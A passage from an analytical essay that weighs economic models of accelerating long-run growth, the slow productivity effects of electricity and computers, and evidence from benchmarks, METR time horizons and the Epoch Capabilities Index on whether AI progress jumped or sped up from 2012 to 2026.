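He has nevertheless kept to the general forecast. *Testing My Growth Model*, a later post on his blog Overcoming Bias, predicts that within a century or so the economy will switch to doubling every month or faster, and that the switch will take no more than five years. It concedes that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

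### How a smooth curve reaches infinity

Now suppose that there are no modes, and that each doubling of output halves the time needed for the next one. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the following ones take 500, 250, 125 and so on. For a first doubling time *T*, the total is:

*T* + *T*/2 + *T*/4 + *T*/8 + … = 2*T*

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 2,000 years, and output becomes infinite at the end of that period. No date on this curve is special, because the next doubling always takes half of the time that remains.

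The general form of the curve is:

growth rate = *s* × output^B

where *s* is a constant and *B* measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential. If *B* is 1, each doubling time is half the previous one, as in the example. Any value above 0 eventually leads to infinity. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, which makes each doubling time 68% of the one before, so that all of them fit into a little over three times the first.

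In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and, apparently as a joke, predicted that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave the curve an economic explanation. An invention costs the same to discover however many people use it, and a larger population contains more potential inventors. Kremer therefore assumes that technology improves at a rate proportional to population:

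growth of technology = *g* × population

where *g* is research productivity per person. He also assumes that before modern times better technology led to more people rather than richer people. As in the model of England's economy, income per person equals technology ÷ population^α when land is fixed. For income to stay constant, population must grow 1/α times as fast as technology:

growth of population = (*g* ÷ α) × population

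This is the hyperbolic curve with *B* equal to 1. If α is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people, who then produce more ideas.

The same loop works for output if people invest part of what they produce in every input to production. In an example from Roodman's post for Open Philanthropy, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so it triples all four inputs and output rises ninefold, to 36. After one more generation, output reaches 1,764.

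Kremer's best evidence for the loop comes from comparing isolated regions, not from the doubtful time series. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the regions' levels of technology did rank by size, with the Old World first and Tasmania last. Four regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24. Population density mostly followed the same order, with 4.85 people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.36 in the Americas and 0.026 in Australia.

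This supports the mechanism, but four regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available. The model predicts the order of the regions better than the sizes of the differences between them. When Kremer set the model to match the Old World, it predicted only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated density.

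Kremer also tested whether the relation between population and its growth changed in 1800. He found no clear break in the full data, but could find one if he left out the data after 1960.

### Was the industrial revolution on the curve?

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, added chance to the hyperbolic model. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions raise or lower output, and each shock affects later growth because the economy then grows from the new level. He fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one of the first twenty, output exploded before 3000 BC, while in others it had not by AD 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, its median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

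Roodman's curve without the random shocks follows the historical data closely. On a suitably scaled graph, he writes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to "gentle ripples". But in a stricter test, he fitted the model for each of 14 dates only to earlier data and checked where actual output fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, even though the data used to fit the model by then included the faster growth of the preceding decades. If the model were right, three consecutive results above the 90th percentile would occur somewhere among the 14 dates only about 1% of the time.

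The industrial revolution therefore looks like a break even against a baseline that already includes acceleration, though a much smaller one than against an exponential baseline. Roodman's test can't show whether farming was a break, because his series starts at about the time farming did.

He does not expect infinite output. Inventions take time to spread, which is enough to keep output finite, and a growing economy may run out of something it needs. In one of his simulations, growth used up natural resources, and output shot up and then collapsed. He interprets the infinity as a sign that long-run growth is unstable and that output could rise or fall very fast.

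### Garfinkel's critique

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel found little support for the hyperbolic curve, partly because he doubted the quality of the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

Garfinkel also argues that the fit depends on the last few centuries. A world with no growth until 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also produce a positive *B*, even though its growth rate rose in a single step. He therefore estimated *B* for population using only data from 10,000 BC up to various dates, and found that it was not clearly above zero until the data extended to about 1750. For data up to 1700, the plausible range was roughly −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of 1 but only narrowly excludes the 0.55 that Roodman estimated for output.

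The result depends on the method. When Garfinkel gave longer periods more weight, he found that *B* was above zero for most of the time before industrialization, but mainly because of one growth rate, the one for 10,000 to 5000 BC. Kremer, whose data go back a million years, had found a significant relation at all dates after 4000 BC when he weighted periods by length. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much to trust a few estimates for very early periods.

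Garfinkel also objects that the causal story doesn't match what historians describe. Much of China's growth before 1800 seems to have come from new crops and from turning marshes and hillsides into farmland, with new machines playing a small part. China also had about 30 times as many people as Britain in the early modern period, yet Britain produced most of the key industrial inventions. Garfinkel leans towards a phase transition, in which some barrier to growth disappeared or some new feedback began. As evidence that barriers can matter more than population, he notes that South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history.

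### The replies

In the comments, Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. But he pointed out that removing them does not favour separate steps, because it removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and one of the main pieces against it, which is that growth in that period was slower than the curve predicts. He noted that three exponentials have more adjustable parameters than one hyperbola, so they should fit better even if they are wrong. This weakens Hanson's comparison, in which the best hyperbola had an average error of 10%.

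Christiano suspects that people take the steps seriously mainly because they already think of history as a series of revolutions. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber raises a similar doubt about the opposite view, asking whether great events seem to come ever faster only because of how people remember the past.

Christiano replied to Garfinkel's example of China that the random shocks in a model like Roodman's can shift an industrial revolution by about 500 years, so it hardly matters which region came first. That answers the example, but only because the model predicts so little about when or where growth will take off. Garfinkel responded that farming and industrial economies differ in so many ways, including their energy sources, institutions and use of science, that one equation is unlikely to describe both. Christiano thought a long list of differences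 made a sudden break less likely, unless something caused them all to change together.

The two views can also be combined. Roodman wrote in the same discussion that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic", and Jones (1999) built a model with elements of both in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*

Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a "reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with continuous acceleration. He argues that his conclusions would hold even if Garfinkel were right, because Hanson's growth modes also suggest that an economic explosion this century is plausible. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes growth will stay constant. It gives much less support to any particular date or speed, because Hanson extrapolated from so few transitions, as Karnofsky partly acknowledges.

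Garfinkel seems right that the two models can't be distinguished using data from before 1700. But that is a reason to be uncertain about both, and Garfinkel himself describes the situation as one of ignorance.

### The slowdown since about 1960

Growth since about 1960 is a problem for both models, and the data for this period are good. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. On Roodman's curve without random shocks, growth should have reached about 6.5% a year by 2019. In his stricter test, the last four results, all since 1990, were low. Hanson's preferred model also predicted faster growth, rising toward nearly 12% a year.

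Kremer argues that the loop between people and ideas has broken. Above a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer, so better technology no longer produces a larger population. This accounts for the slowdown in population growth, and Kremer built it into the fuller version of his model. To explain why technological progress hasn't kept accelerating either, he needs a further assumption, such as that each advance makes the next one harder.

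Those who believe in separate steps can argue that an established growth mode should produce steady growth, although this doesn't resolve the problems with Hanson's fitted version. The slowdown is also consistent with a one-off transition. One commenter on Garfinkel's essay suggested that people may already have made most of the transformative inventions, in which case growth will fade. Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that nobody can yet tell whether this one is permanent or a pause of a century or so. Christiano thinks decades of slower growth make further stagnation more likely, but his best single guess is still an eventual acceleration.

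In the essay *Macrohistory in Six Facts* (November 2026), the economist Halperin asks which of two historical trends a forecaster should use as a baseline. US income per person has grown by a steady 2% a year for about 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. But the time world output takes to double has fallen from about 100,000 years to about 35.

However, one trend is for income per person and the other is for total output. A doubling time of 35 years corresponds to 2% growth, the American rate per person, whereas total world output most recently doubled in 19 years. Income per person can grow steadily in the richest country while world output speeds up, because world output also depends on population and on poorer countries catching up. Both sources of growth should weaken this century, so Roodman considers growth of 2.5% a year or less a reasonable forecast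 for anyone who ignores the very long run.

### What would count as the next break

Suppose that world output rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to $500 trillion in 2037, and is then growing by nearly 20% a year. At the 2000 to 2019 growth rate, reaching that level would have taken about 53 years, so output would be about 35 years ahead of that exponential trend. Its growth rate would also have risen fivefold. But output would be exactly on Roodman's curve, so there would be no discontinuity relative to that trend.

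In Hanson's preferred model, whether AGI would be a break depends on how fast it made the economy grow. Growth of up to nearly 12% a year would only complete the shift to industry. An economy that doubled every few weeks would be a new growth mode and therefore a break, though such breaks have happened before. A great acceleration would also be a break under Garfinkel's phase transition view. He thinks that two earlier surges would still imply a better than even chance of at least one more, but would not indicate when.

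The models also differ on whether growth without acceleration would fit the trend. If world output keeps growing by 3% or 4% a year until 2070, that would continue the industrial era's pattern under the separate-steps model but fall far below the trend under the accelerating-curve model.

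## Electricity and computers

The United States has gone about 150 years without a large, lasting change in its growth rate. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) reports that income per person grew by an average of 2.03% a year from 1870 to 2007, a roughly sixteenfold increase. Over the same period Americans got electric light, cars, antibiotics, computers and the internet.

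Growth averaged 1.76% a year before 1929 and 2.23% afterwards, partly because statisticians changed how they measured prices and output. Without adjusting for those changes, income in 2007 was about 21 years ahead of the pre-1929 trend. This lead built up over 78 years. If it had appeared in one step, it would have passed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate jump. By comparison, British income was about 850 years ahead of its old trend by 1913.

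Electricity and computers are the standard examples of general-purpose technologies. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued that such technologies make research more productive in the industries that use them, so one invention leads to many others. Later writers extended the list to waterwheels, railways, lasers and even the factory system. In *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, David and Wright (2003) worry that history may be too short to contain so many revolutions.

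Electricity and computers improved many industries, yet growth hardly changed, partly because these technologies took decades to have their full effect.

### From one large motor to many small ones

A nineteenth-century factory usually had a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts under the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. Machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, all the shafts turned even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Turning the shafts alone took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power.

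Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in 1881. At first, factories that switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

In the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and short shaft, so they could switch off one group while the others kept running. This typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. But fuel made up at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

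The large gains came when factories put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also use lighter, single-storey buildings, because the roof no longer had to support heavy shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric drive often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

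Few factories made this change quickly. The economic historian Paul David explained why in a 1990 article, which Pethokoukis (2023) quotes in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. Replacing "still serviceable" factories built for steam or water power was not profitable, and architects and engineers had to work out the new designs for many kinds of industry. Electricity from power companies also stayed fairly expensive until about the First World War. The figures below come from Devine, David and Wright, and David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*.

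| Year | Electric motors' share of the power driving US factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | About 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% |

### The surge of the 1920s

For about three decades before 1919, productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to both labour and capital) grew by less than 1% a year. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, which David and Wright call a "remarkable discontinuity". Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so there was probably a common cause.

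Output per hour of work in manufacturing shows a similar break. In Devine's figures it rose by 87% in the forty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. On an exponential baseline, this put manufacturing about 25 years ahead of its trend by 1929, which counts as a moderate jump if the data come once a decade. During the 1920s, productivity rose by 76% in manufacturing but by only 14% in farming and 22% in the private economy as a whole. Electrification therefore coincided with a discontinuity in factory productivity, about forty years after the first power stations, but not with one in national income per person.

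Rising wages, as well as electricity, may have sped up productivity growth in American industry. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to use labour more efficiently. But American immigration policy can't directly explain why productivity growth also rose elsewhere. In British manufacturing, it rose from 0.6% a year before the war to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, and in Japan it rose from 2.2% to 4.3% in the 1920s.

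The delay was also shorter for countries that started later. British factories had caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s, and Japan's switch to electric power was more complete than America's by 1930. Both countries could copy designs that American firms had spent decades developing. The American timetable alone therefore doesn't show that AGI will take decades to spread, because American firms spent much of that time learning how to use electric power.

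### Computers and the Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2% a year between 1979 and 1997, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. The slow growth in productivity despite the spread of computers became known as the Solow paradox.

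David answered that it was too early to see the effect. In 1990 the microprocessor was about twenty years old, as Edison's power stations had been in 1900. Computers' share of the services that American businesses got from their equipment rose from 0.56% in 1979 to 13.8% in 1990, so by then they were about as widespread as electric motors had been in factories early in the century. Firms also tended to fit computers into their old systems. Many used personal computers as terminals for a central mainframe, much as the first electric factories had used a motor to turn the old shafts.

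*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reviews several other explanations, including the possibility that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. Official statistics also missed some improvements, such as the ability to book a flight by telephone at any hour. Triplett doubted the comparison with electricity because computers had become cheaper so much faster than electricity had. David replied that the prices of computer services and electric power had fallen at similar rates, by about 8% and 7% a year. But his electricity figure covers 1899 to 1948. At a comparably early stage, from 1892 to 1902, the price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year, which supports Triplett.

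Productivity growth did recover. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, puts it at roughly 3% a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Cato Institute's *Understanding the Growth Slowdown* dates the recovery from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s and calls growth since then slow. If the boom lasted ten years, it left output per hour about 15 years ahead of the 1979 to 1997 trend. But growth during the boom was slower than the postwar trend of 3.4%, so whether it counts as an acceleration depends on which earlier period is the baseline.

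Both surges faded after about a decade. Manufacturing productivity growth fell from over 5% a year in the 1920s to just under 2% between 1929 and 1937. The pattern fits a one-time gain from reorganising work, which raises the growth rate only while firms are making the change.

### Two readings of a flat growth rate

An office desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing by about 2% a year. The simplest reading is that general-purpose technologies are among the many inventions that make up normal growth, rather than discontinuities. On that reading, someone who expects AI to resemble electricity should expect growth to stay near 2%. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone likewise rank electricity below the industrial revolution.

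But Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, suggests that great inventions like these may have kept growth from falling. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) likewise raises the possibility that the economy needed all of them just to maintain its 2% pace.

Income per person shows no large break on either reading. The readings differ on how much the technologies changed income compared with what would have happened without them. Suppose growth would have fallen to 1% a year without electricity. After forty years, income would have been about a third lower than it actually was, but a chart of actual income would show only steady growth of 2% a year.

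This offsetting effect is plausible because ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Fernald and Jones use a model in which, when growth is steady,

growth of ideas = γ × growth in the number of researchers

where γ measures how much new knowledge comes from extra research effort. Between 1950 and 2007, the number of researchers in advanced countries grew by 4.2% a year, while the stock of ideas, as the model measures it, grew by 1.61%. This makes γ about 0.38. Research effort rose more than tenfold just to keep ideas growing at the same percentage rate. If the number of researchers had stopped rising, the model implies that the growth of ideas would eventually have faded to nothing.

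The same figures suggest that growth also stayed steady because countries kept putting more people into research and education. Of the roughly 2% annual growth in output per hour, Fernald and Jones attribute 1.2 percentage points to the rising share of workers doing research, 0.4 to better education and skills, and 0.4 to population growth. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, Jones (2023) stresses that the gains from education and a rising research share are temporary. However, this explanation overlaps with the one about great inventions, because some of the researchers counted in the model developed the computer.

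### What evidence could separate them

Timing offers one test of whether new technologies offset a decline. If they do, growth should weaken as an old technology runs out of improvements and recover as the next one matures. The slow decades before 1919, the slump from the early 1970s and the slowdown after the mid-2000s all fit this pattern. But many theories could explain just two surges, and the idea is hard to refute if its supporters can always say that growth would otherwise have been lower.

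Comparing places or industries that adopted a technology at different times would be more convincing, if the timing had little to do with their prospects. The technology was probably offsetting a decline if late adopters slowed down while early adopters kept growing, but probably not if both grew at the same rate. David and Wright found that the American industries that electrified most in the 1920s also tended to get more output from their capital. This is evidence of a real effect, but those industries may have had better managers or more to gain from electricity.

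Economists can also estimate how much growth came from machines taking over tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that the productivity of capital within individual tasks has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Productivity at a task therefore grows faster once machines take it over from people. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they estimate that automation accounts for around half of past growth.

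Subtracting half of 2% growth would leave 1%, as in the electricity example. The true loss was probably smaller, because without automation inventors would have worked on something else. Even so, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that these technologies made little difference. It doesn't show how much each one contributed, so the case for a large hidden effect is stronger for automation in general than for electricity or computers alone.

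### Would AI fall short of the computer boom?

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, argued in May 2026 that AI will probably not match even the brief boom that computers produced. Computers made calculation and the search for information faster, and people could mostly trust the results, such as the arithmetic in a spreadsheet. AI produces text and code that can look right but be wrong, so someone with the relevant expertise has to check it, a burden Frey calls the "verification tax".

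Suppose a report takes an expert ten hours to write. If AI drafts it in one hour and the expert checks it in three, the work takes four hours, which is 2.5 times as fast. An instant draft would make it only 3.3 times as fast, because the checking would still take three hours. If checking took nine hours, the one-hour draft would save no time.

Frey supports this with two studies. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support workers by about 14%, in standardised work where answers are fairly easy to judge. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19% longer when they could use AI, partly because they had to review and correct its output. The second study used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Frey also cites a measure of American productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms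 used their workers and machines, that rose by only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025. But Solow's observation in 1987 was equally discouraging, and the computer boom began less than a decade later.

The strongest objection is that AI can also take over the checking. If better tools cut the expert's three hours of checking to half an hour, the report would take an hour and a half, and the work would be almost seven times as fast. Jones expects bottlenecks to slow growth at first, and growth to speed up as machines take over those steps too. An AI that matched people across most cognitive tasks could presumably both write and check a report, so checking is a bottleneck mainly for systems that fall short of AGI.

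Frey could reply that somebody still has to take responsibility for the result. A federal judge in Texas, for example, requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any text drafted by AI. Such rules could slow AI's effects in law, medicine and finance for years, however capable the systems are. They matter less in programming. Frey accepts that AI can speed up programming work that is easy to test, and firms can reorganise projects around automated tests, much as factory owners rebuilt their plants around small motors.

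## AI capabilities from 2012 to 2026

Researchers have tested AI systems for decades, so there is enough data to check whether AI capabilities have already jumped. The most useful metrics are test scores, the length of the tasks that AI can finish, and an index that combines many tests. As before, a jump means a gain that would have taken at least ten years on the metric's earlier trend. By this standard, AI has made no clear jump since 2012, but around 2024 it began to improve about twice as fast.

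### Chess and image recognition

AI Impacts surveyed two AI trends and found no jump in either equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate. The ratings of the best chess programs rose fairly smoothly from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress. Programs overtook the best human players during this period, which made headlines, but their ratings did not jump when it happened.

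AlexNet, the program whose success led most AI researchers to adopt neural networks, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 with an error rate of 16.4%. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. At that pace of 2.4 points a year, the 9.4-point fall in 2012 would have taken almost four years instead of one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. If the error rate had instead been falling by a constant percentage each year, AlexNet was about four years ahead.

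Two earlier contests are a very short baseline, and Grace lists AlexNet among the cases without a robust discontinuity. But the error rate kept falling, reaching 6.7% in 2014. It fell by an average of 36% a year from 2011 to 2014, compared with 9% from 2010 to 2011. AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of a growth-rate break than a jump.

### Approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) bases its safety plans on approximate continuity, the assumption that general AI capabilities will not jump while the inputs to them rise gradually.

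The assumption allows very fast progress in calendar time, as well as other surprises. One skill could improve suddenly, because the assumption covers only general capability. A company that abruptly used a thousand times more compute might also see a jump in capability, because its inputs would not have grown gradually.

Google DeepMind needs to assume continuity because its method is to test safety measures on existing models and correct mistakes as they appear. If AI went in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, developers would very likely fail to foresee some major problem. If progress is roughly continuous, they can prepare for the next few increases in scale and leave far more capable systems for later.

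The best evidence for continuity comes from broad benchmarks, which are large collections of test questions. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Owen, 2024) tests how well scores can be predicted from the compute used to train each model. When extrapolated across a tenfold increase in compute, the predictions for the average score on a varied set of hard tasks were off by an average of 6 percentage points. Predictions for individual tasks were off by an average of 18 points.

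General capability therefore seems to rise more smoothly than any one skill, partly because an average of hundreds of skills would look smooth even if each one arrived abruptly at a different time. This is reassuring for people worried about a sudden leap to AGI, but less so for a safety team worried about one dangerous skill, such as hacking.

### Emergent abilities

On some tasks, large models succeed where all smaller ones fail. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and called them emergent. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 rarely added three-digit numbers correctly, while the largest usually did. Someone who had tested only the small versions would not have expected the largest to succeed.

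Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, then:

chance of completing the task = (accuracy per step)¹⁰

| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Tasks completed |
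|---|---|---|
| 65% | 6.5 | 1% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

Accuracy per step rises by 15 points from each row to the next. The first increase raises the share of completed tasks by 9 points and the second by 49, so steady improvement in accuracy looks like a sudden breakthrough in task completion.

Schaeffer and his colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on one large benchmark appeared under two scoring rules, one of which gave no credit for partly correct answers. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, the sudden gains mostly became smooth. They also made abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition models by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

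However, people often care about the whole task. A program with one serious bug may be worthless, and a customer whose AI agent goes from completing 11% of its jobs to 60% has seen a real change. This jump, like the one made by the planes that crossed the Atlantic in 1919, is real on the metric that people value, but someone who followed the underlying trend could have predicted it.

The scoring rule also can't explain every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their ability to predict text in training passed a certain level, even with a smooth scoring rule.

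### Scores with a floor and a ceiling

The largest recent gains are on two tests of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-2 uses visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

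Percentage scores exaggerate suddenness because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. A model that is far too weak for a test scores almost nothing, and so does one that is twice as good but still too weak. Statisticians often describe the relation with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−ability))

where ability is measured relative to the difficulty of the test.

| Ability | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
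|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

If ability rises by two units every six months, the score hardly moves for the first six months, gains 76 points in the year around the midpoint of the curve, and then seems to stall. On this curve, going from 3% to 95.8% takes 6.6 units of ability. A steady gain of 1.1 units every three months, which would still be very fast progress, would have produced the whole rise on ARC-AGI-2 in 18 months without any jump in ability.

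Scores on new tests tend to start near zero because the designers choose problems that current models can't solve. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has no earlier trend, and nobody can calculate how many years of progress the rise in its scores represents. The scores also depend on the setup as well as the model. With a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, almost 30 points more than it scored on the standard setup.

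### The length of tasks

One way to avoid a fixed ceiling is to measure the length of the tasks AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled professionals it pays to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the model has an even chance of success.

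A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, and the model usually finishes much sooner. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks, and success on individual tasks of similar length can vary widely. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

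Time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019. METR (2026) estimated in January that they had doubled about every 196 days over the whole period and every 131 days since 2023. Its previous estimate for the years since 2023 was 165 days, with an error range of 129 to 211.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is within the error range of January's estimate, whose lower end was 107 days. Progress has been faster since 2023 than before, but these figures don't show a further acceleration during 2026.

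The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that affects all models by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

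Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem in results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed through the easy range in about 2023 and 2024, so some of their apparent progress in those years came from how little difficulty rises in that range. This can't explain the fast growth since then, which was in the harder range.

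*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a separate set of machine-learning tasks, finds a similar pace, with time horizons doubling every 4.8 months (range 3.8 to 5.8). But it estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, while METR estimated about 12.

### A faster trend since 2024

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each AI system's ability, so the index can keep measuring progress after systems reach the top score on an old benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

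The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI estimates the rate for non-reasoning models at 6 points a year. Individual scores are less certain than the trend. The 90% range for o3, for example, is 145 to 149.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested whether the acceleration was real. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four metrics and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three metrics (the index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics tests), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several other accelerating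 curves predicted the results almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. The fourth metric, based on the same family of machine-learning tasks as *WeirdML Time Horizons*, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

The first reasoning model on the index, o1-mini, scored about 137 in September 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November 2026. At the old rate of 6 points a year, that gain would have taken a little over six years instead of two, so AI is about four years ahead of its earlier trend. This is a growth-rate break, but the lead is still under the ten-year threshold.

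Fable 5.2 is also above the newer trend. A line that starts at GPT-5's score and rises by 14 points a year would have reached about 168 by then, so the model is roughly half a year ahead. Bogaart and her colleagues point out that the model is only one data point.

The size of the break depends on the scale. A point on the index has no fixed meaning, unlike a kilogram or an hour, and the statistical model behind the index determines whether the step from 150 to 160 equals the step from 160 to 170. Perfect scores are a particular problem because a score of 100% on an S-shaped curve implies infinite ability. Epoch AI therefore has to cap such scores, and Tim H (2026) finds in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the cap affects the results.

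It is harder to say whether the break of 2024 violates approximate continuity. According to Bogaart and her colleagues, the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. AI capabilities improved faster while hardware growth slowed, so total compute doesn't explain the break.

Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, might explain the rapid growth in AI capabilities. AI companies had used little of their compute for it, so they could increase its share very quickly. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, therefore predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of that compute. METR's November figures show no slowdown so far.

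### A second acceleration?

Some researchers think there was another break in late 2025. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI's contribution to research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

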